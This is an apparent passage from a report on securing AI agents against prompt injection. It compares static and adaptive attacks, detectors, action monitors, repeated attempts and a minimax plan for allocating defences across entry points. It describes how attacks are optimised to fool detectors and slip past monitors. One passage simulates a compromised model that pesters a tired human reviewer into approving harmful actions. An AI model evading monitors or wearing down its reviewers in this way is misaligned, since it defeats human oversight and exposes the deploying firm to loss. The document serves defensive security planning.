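The team then attacked each defence with a search program that was tailored to the defence and could read the model's internal parameters. The program added a string of text to the attack and kept changing it, favouring changes that made the model more likely to call the attacker's tool. Against detectors, it also favoured strings that the detector classed as harmless. The attack success rate exceeded 50% against every defence on both agents. A detector that had flagged 61% of the original attacks flagged only 1% of the rewritten ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

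The defended Llama agent was therefore easier to attack than the undefended one, but only because the attacker had improved. The main comparison pairs a fixed attack on an undefended agent with an optimised attack on a defended one, so it doesn't show how much any defence slowed the attacker down. Most attackers also can't read the internal parameters of a commercial model.

Most of the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) needed only the system's outputs, which answers the objection about parameters. The researchers tested 12 defences and chose the attack they expected to work best on each. In each round, the automated attacks generated new text, scored it and used the most promising versions to guide the next round. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

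| Kind of defence | Examples | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting; repeating the user's request | Above 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Separate filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the check |

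Static attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. In tests by Sakib and colleagues, which used a fixed template, repeating the user's request had also nearly halved attacks through tool results.

The table can't show which defence is best, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original evaluation, so the tasks and standards differ. Two of the 12 defences also target jailbreaks instead of prompt injection. The attackers had ample computing power. Against the filters, they also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a firm would have no reason to reveal. The study is strong evidence that a low success rate for static attacks doesn't show that a defence works, but it gives little idea of how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

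People still found attacks that the programs missed. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. The human figure pools the efforts of many people, so it is weak evidence of any one competitor's skill.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. For the office assistant, an inbox filter might stop most mass-produced attacks but do little against an attacker who had studied the firm. The firm could then estimate the loss from each kind of attacker separately and lower its estimates only for the attacks the filter is likely to stop.

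### What newer models and defences have changed

Defence developers have started to report results against adaptive attackers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) introduces RETA, which trains a model to check whether each instruction it reads is relevant to the user's task. The training examples come from a simulated attacker rewarded for variety, much as in PIPETTE. Across six kinds of adaptive attack, the average success rate was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another, and no kind reached 10%.

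These results are much better than any in the 2025 studies. But RETA's developers ran the tests themselves, and their attackers could see only the model's outputs. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke also had near-zero attack success rates in their original reports. A test by an outside team free to choose its attacks would be more convincing.

The models themselves have also improved. In browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% of the time against Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published two months later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, but warns that the newer model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

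Cheaper models are catching up with larger ones in resisting attacks, but unevenly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a budget model, largely matched Anthropic's most capable models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate benchmark from Gray Swan, it was less resistant than the larger models, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. A firm that switches to a budget model might therefore need to move its agents' use of graphical interfaces up its ranking of vulnerable parts.

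### Two monitors that looked alike

Some defences don't depend on the model's judgement. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared several monitors, ordinary programs that inspect each action the model proposes and decide whether to allow it. The simplest had only a list of permitted tools. Two others also checked the details of each call, such as an email's recipient, and one of these was more careful with details written in unusual ways. The strictest allowed only what the user's task required and restricted where confidential data could go.

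The team built 13 tasks with 12 simulated tools and counted an attack as a success if it caused any action the user hadn't authorised. The adaptive attacker could make up to 25 attempts, vary the details of each call and remember which versions the monitor had blocked.

| Monitor | One static attempt | Up to 25 adaptive attempts | Attack variants allowed (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 53% | 85% | 27 |
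| Basic checks | 15% | 85% | 18 |
| Careful checks | 15% | 31% | 6 |
| Only what the task requires | 4% | 8% | 1 |

After one static attempt, the basic and careful checks looked equally good. The adaptive attacker succeeded 84.6% of the time against the basic checks and 30.8% of the time against the careful ones, and the basic checks were no better than the list of tools. The static attack didn't vary the details of its calls, so it never exposed the difference.

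Those percentages match 11 and 4 of the 13 tasks. With 25 attempts, the attacker apparently succeeded on every task where the monitor had a gap, so the rates are roughly the share of tasks with gaps. More attempts would probably not have changed the rates much, but a different set of tasks could have.

The comparison used working monitors, tools and search for variants, but it simulated the model's behaviour with a formula that set how often the model obeyed the attacker. When Aljumaily and colleagues replaced the formula with rates measured on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two monitors' figures after ten attempts were 84.4% and 30.7%. The gap between the monitors therefore doesn't depend much on the formula.

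The team also ran complete tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, but only with static attacks. Attacks got past the basic checks in 10% of runs with the smaller model and 21% with the larger one, compared with 9% and 22% for the careful checks. This agrees with the simulation, in which the monitors looked alike until the attacker adapted. No test has yet shown the gap between the monitors with a real model and an adaptive attacker.

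Other results from the simulation are less reliable. Persistent attacks succeeded 100% of the time against every defence inside the prompt, largely because the simulation assumed that such defences weaken with each attempt. That assumption may be wrong, because no attack succeeded in the runs with Qwen2.5-7B when the agent combined spotlighting with a detector. However, the attackers in those runs didn't adapt to the detector. The strictest monitor also had an advantage, because its rules matched the definition of an authorised action that the team used to score the attacks, whereas a firm writing its own rules would make mistakes.

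Even the strictest monitor can't check whether permitted content is true. In the runs with real models, every attack that got past it involved a false statement in a report the agent was allowed to write. An attacker who finds one permission blocked may therefore keep the same entry point and switch to another permission. If the office assistant could pay only approved suppliers, an attacker might still get it to overpay one. The firm should calculate the remaining loss for whole routes, because a monitor may just move the harm from one permission to another.

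### Trying more often

An attacker can gain a lot from persistence without rewriting anything. Anthropic reports results on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, which the testers had selected because they worked on several models. The attack texts were therefore fixed, and the only advantage from extra attempts was the chance to use more of them:

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
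|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The successes seem to have been clustered, as in other tests. If attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol had been independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would have been about 38%, which is higher than the measured rate. The comparison between companies is imperfect because Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards.

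Safeguards can be much less effective against a persistent attacker. In the graphical-interface test of Claude Opus 4.6, they reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat. A firm can make attempts harder to repeat, for example by blocking a sender after the first suspicious message. This helps most at entry points like the inbox, where much of the risk comes from the number of attempts. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, which its tests don't count against the attacker.

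Requests to human reviewers need a limit too. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a compromised model that kept asking a tired reviewer to approve harmful actions. With no monitor, the model got a severe action approved in every run. When software refused every request after the first, it succeeded in 17.3% of runs. The reviewer's error rate was an assumption, but a limit should still help, because a reviewer who usually catches bad requests will eventually miss one if the requests never stop.

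### Moving to another entry point

Researchers know less about how attackers move between entry points. In the automated tests from 2025, the benchmark fixed where the attack text went, so the attacker could change its wording but not its location. A firm can still anticipate such moves by measuring every entry point again after it installs a defence.

The system card for Opus 5 gives results for three kinds of work, each exposing the agent to different content. These are the figures with extended reasoning switched on:

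| Kind of work | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Browser use had the highest attack success rate per attempt of the three without safeguards and the lowest with them. An attacker who knew this would have a reason to move from web pages to code. The change was even larger for Claude Mythos 5, whose browser rate fell from 29.7% to zero. Its coding rate barely moved, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and attackers broke more coding scenarios with safeguards (11) than without them (8), though that difference is probably due to chance.

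The new order is uncertain, however. None of the 1,290 browser attempts succeeded, but even if every attempt was independent, that result is consistent with a true rate of about 0.23%, slightly above the measured rate for coding. The browser tests also had an extra safeguard, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, while the coding and computer-use tests used only probes that inspect incoming content.

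The attackers also adapted to different extents. Gray Swan's automated attacker optimised its attacks directly against the computer-use cases, but for coding it had practised on earlier models. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks. If a stronger attacker would do best in the browser, browser use could lose its apparent advantage.

### Protecting against the best remaining route

If attackers move, the firm should judge a plan by the worst route it leaves open. It wants to find

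min over x of max over j of L_j(x),

where x is a way of dividing the available protection and L_j(x) is the loss that remains on route j. For each plan, the firm finds the largest remaining loss, and it then chooses the plan for which that loss is smallest.

This is a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The firm installs its defences first, then the attacker sees them and picks the best remaining route. The firm therefore has to predict the attacker's choice under each defence plan before committing to one.

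The expected monthly losses calculated earlier for the office assistant were 0.87 for email, 1.66 for web pages and 2.0 for the tool description. Suppose the firm has one unit of protection, and each share it spends on a route removes the same share of that route's loss. Spending 30% of the unit on web pages, for example, would remove 30% of 1.66. If x_j is the share spent on route j, the remaining loss is

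L_j(x) = L_j × (1 − x_j).

Here are three ways to spend it:

| Plan | Email | Web page | Tool description | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.87 | 1.66 | 2.0 | 4.53 | 2.0 |
| All on the tool description | 0.87 | 1.66 | 0 | 2.53 | 1.66 |
| 55% tool description, 45% web page | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2.68 | 0.91 |

If attackers keep using every route as before, protecting only the tool description reduces total loss the most. If they switch to the best remaining route, they can still attack through web pages under that plan and cause a loss of 1.66, compared with 0.91 under the split plan.

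The best split makes the remaining losses on the two protected routes equal. If one were higher, attackers would choose it, and the firm could improve the plan by moving some protection there. With a share t on the tool description and the rest on web pages, the losses are equal when

2.0 × (1 − t) = 1.66 × t,

which gives t ≈ 0.55. Email gets nothing because its loss is already below 0.91. It is only just below, though. With about 4% more protection, the firm could bring the other two routes down to 0.87 as well. It would then have to divide any further spending among all three, and each extra amount would lower the largest loss only about half as fast as before.

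The split does 0.15 worse than protecting only the tool description if attackers stay put, but 0.75 better if they move. It is therefore better on average if the firm thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that attackers will move.

Some protection can't be divided, such as a reviewer who has time to check only one route each day. The reviewer could choose the route at random, checking the tool description on 55% of days and web pages on the rest. If a check always stopped an attack, average losses would be the same as in the table. An attacker who knew the odds still wouldn't know which route the reviewer would check that day. But this works less well against a persistent attacker, who can keep trying until the reviewer is checking the other route.

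### Testing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that attackers know the defences. Security researchers often assume this, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does so even for defences outside the model, although its attacker can't alter the defence. A firm can test how much secrecy helps by attacking the same defence with and without a description of how it works. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it, so secrecy provided some protection but not much. Watching the agent react may help an attacker more than reading about its defences, since Conartist's success rate fell sharply when it had to reuse old attacks without feedback.

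Another assumption is that switching routes takes no extra effort, although compromising a tool's supplier is harder than publishing a web page. To test this, the firm could give a team of testers a fixed budget, let them choose any entry point, install a defence halfway through, and record which route they try next. If the testers never find a practical way to reach the supplier, the firm should treat that route as open only to a few capable attackers.

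The attacker may also want something different from what the firm most fears. A thief who only wants money would ignore a route that exposed embarrassing files, even if that route would cause the firm's largest remaining loss. The firm would then lose no more than the minimax figure, provided its estimates of the individual losses were correct. The minimax plan is cautious, but it could waste protection on a route that nobody wants to use.

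The most serious problem is that the losses themselves change when attackers move. The figure of 1.66 for web pages assumed 20 attempts a month. If the people behind the 50 monthly email attacks all switched to web pages, there would be 70 attempts, and the expected loss without protection would be

5 × (1 − 0.98^70) ≈ 3.8.

Web pages would then need about 65% of the protection and the tool description 35%, and the largest loss through any one route would be 1.3. The original split would leave a loss of about 2.1 through web pages. The firm should therefore recalculate each route's loss before dividing its protection, using the number of attempts the route would attract if attackers moved there.

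Errors in the harm weights matter less when a firm divides its protection than when it gives everything to the route at the top of an uncertain ranking. With the lower weight of 15 considered earlier, the tool description's loss would be 1.5. The best division would be about 45% for the tool description, 50% for web pages and 5% for email, leaving a largest loss of 0.83. A firm that had used the original split would face a largest loss of 0.91, only 0.08 higher.

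Protection also may not remove a proportional share of the loss, as the earlier example of halving each success rate showed. Instead of using the formula, the firm can test each defence at two or three levels of spending and use the results as L_j(x).

### Static tests and when to repeat the ranking

Static tests are still useful for checking whether a change has made the deployment less secure. A tester can easily rerun the same few hundred attacks after every software update, and an attack that used to fail but now succeeds reveals a new weakness. Repeating the same attacks also makes results easier to compare, whereas an adaptive attacker may do better just because its search was lucky.

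But a static set needs regular additions. If the firm were to replace careful checks with basic ones by accident, the static attacks in the monitor study wouldn't reveal the mistake. The firm should save the attacks that succeed in adaptive tests, including variations in the details of tool calls, and run them after later changes. It should also replace sets that no longer reveal anything. Anthropic stopped reporting results on the ART benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

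Adaptive tests cost more, so the firm can save them for changes that might alter the ranking. When it adds a defence, it should attack both the protected route and the routes that attackers might use instead. It should also run a new test when it updates an existing safeguard. Anthropic reports that in browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, the old safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

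A deployment needs a new ranking when its tools, permissions or model change, and even a change of settings can be enough. With extended reasoning on, Opus 4.8 was much more vulnerable in browser tests (31.5%) than in coding tests (7.0%). With it off, the rates were almost equal, at 17.8% and 17.4%. A firm that turned off extended reasoning to save money would therefore lower its risk in browser tasks but raise it in coding tasks.
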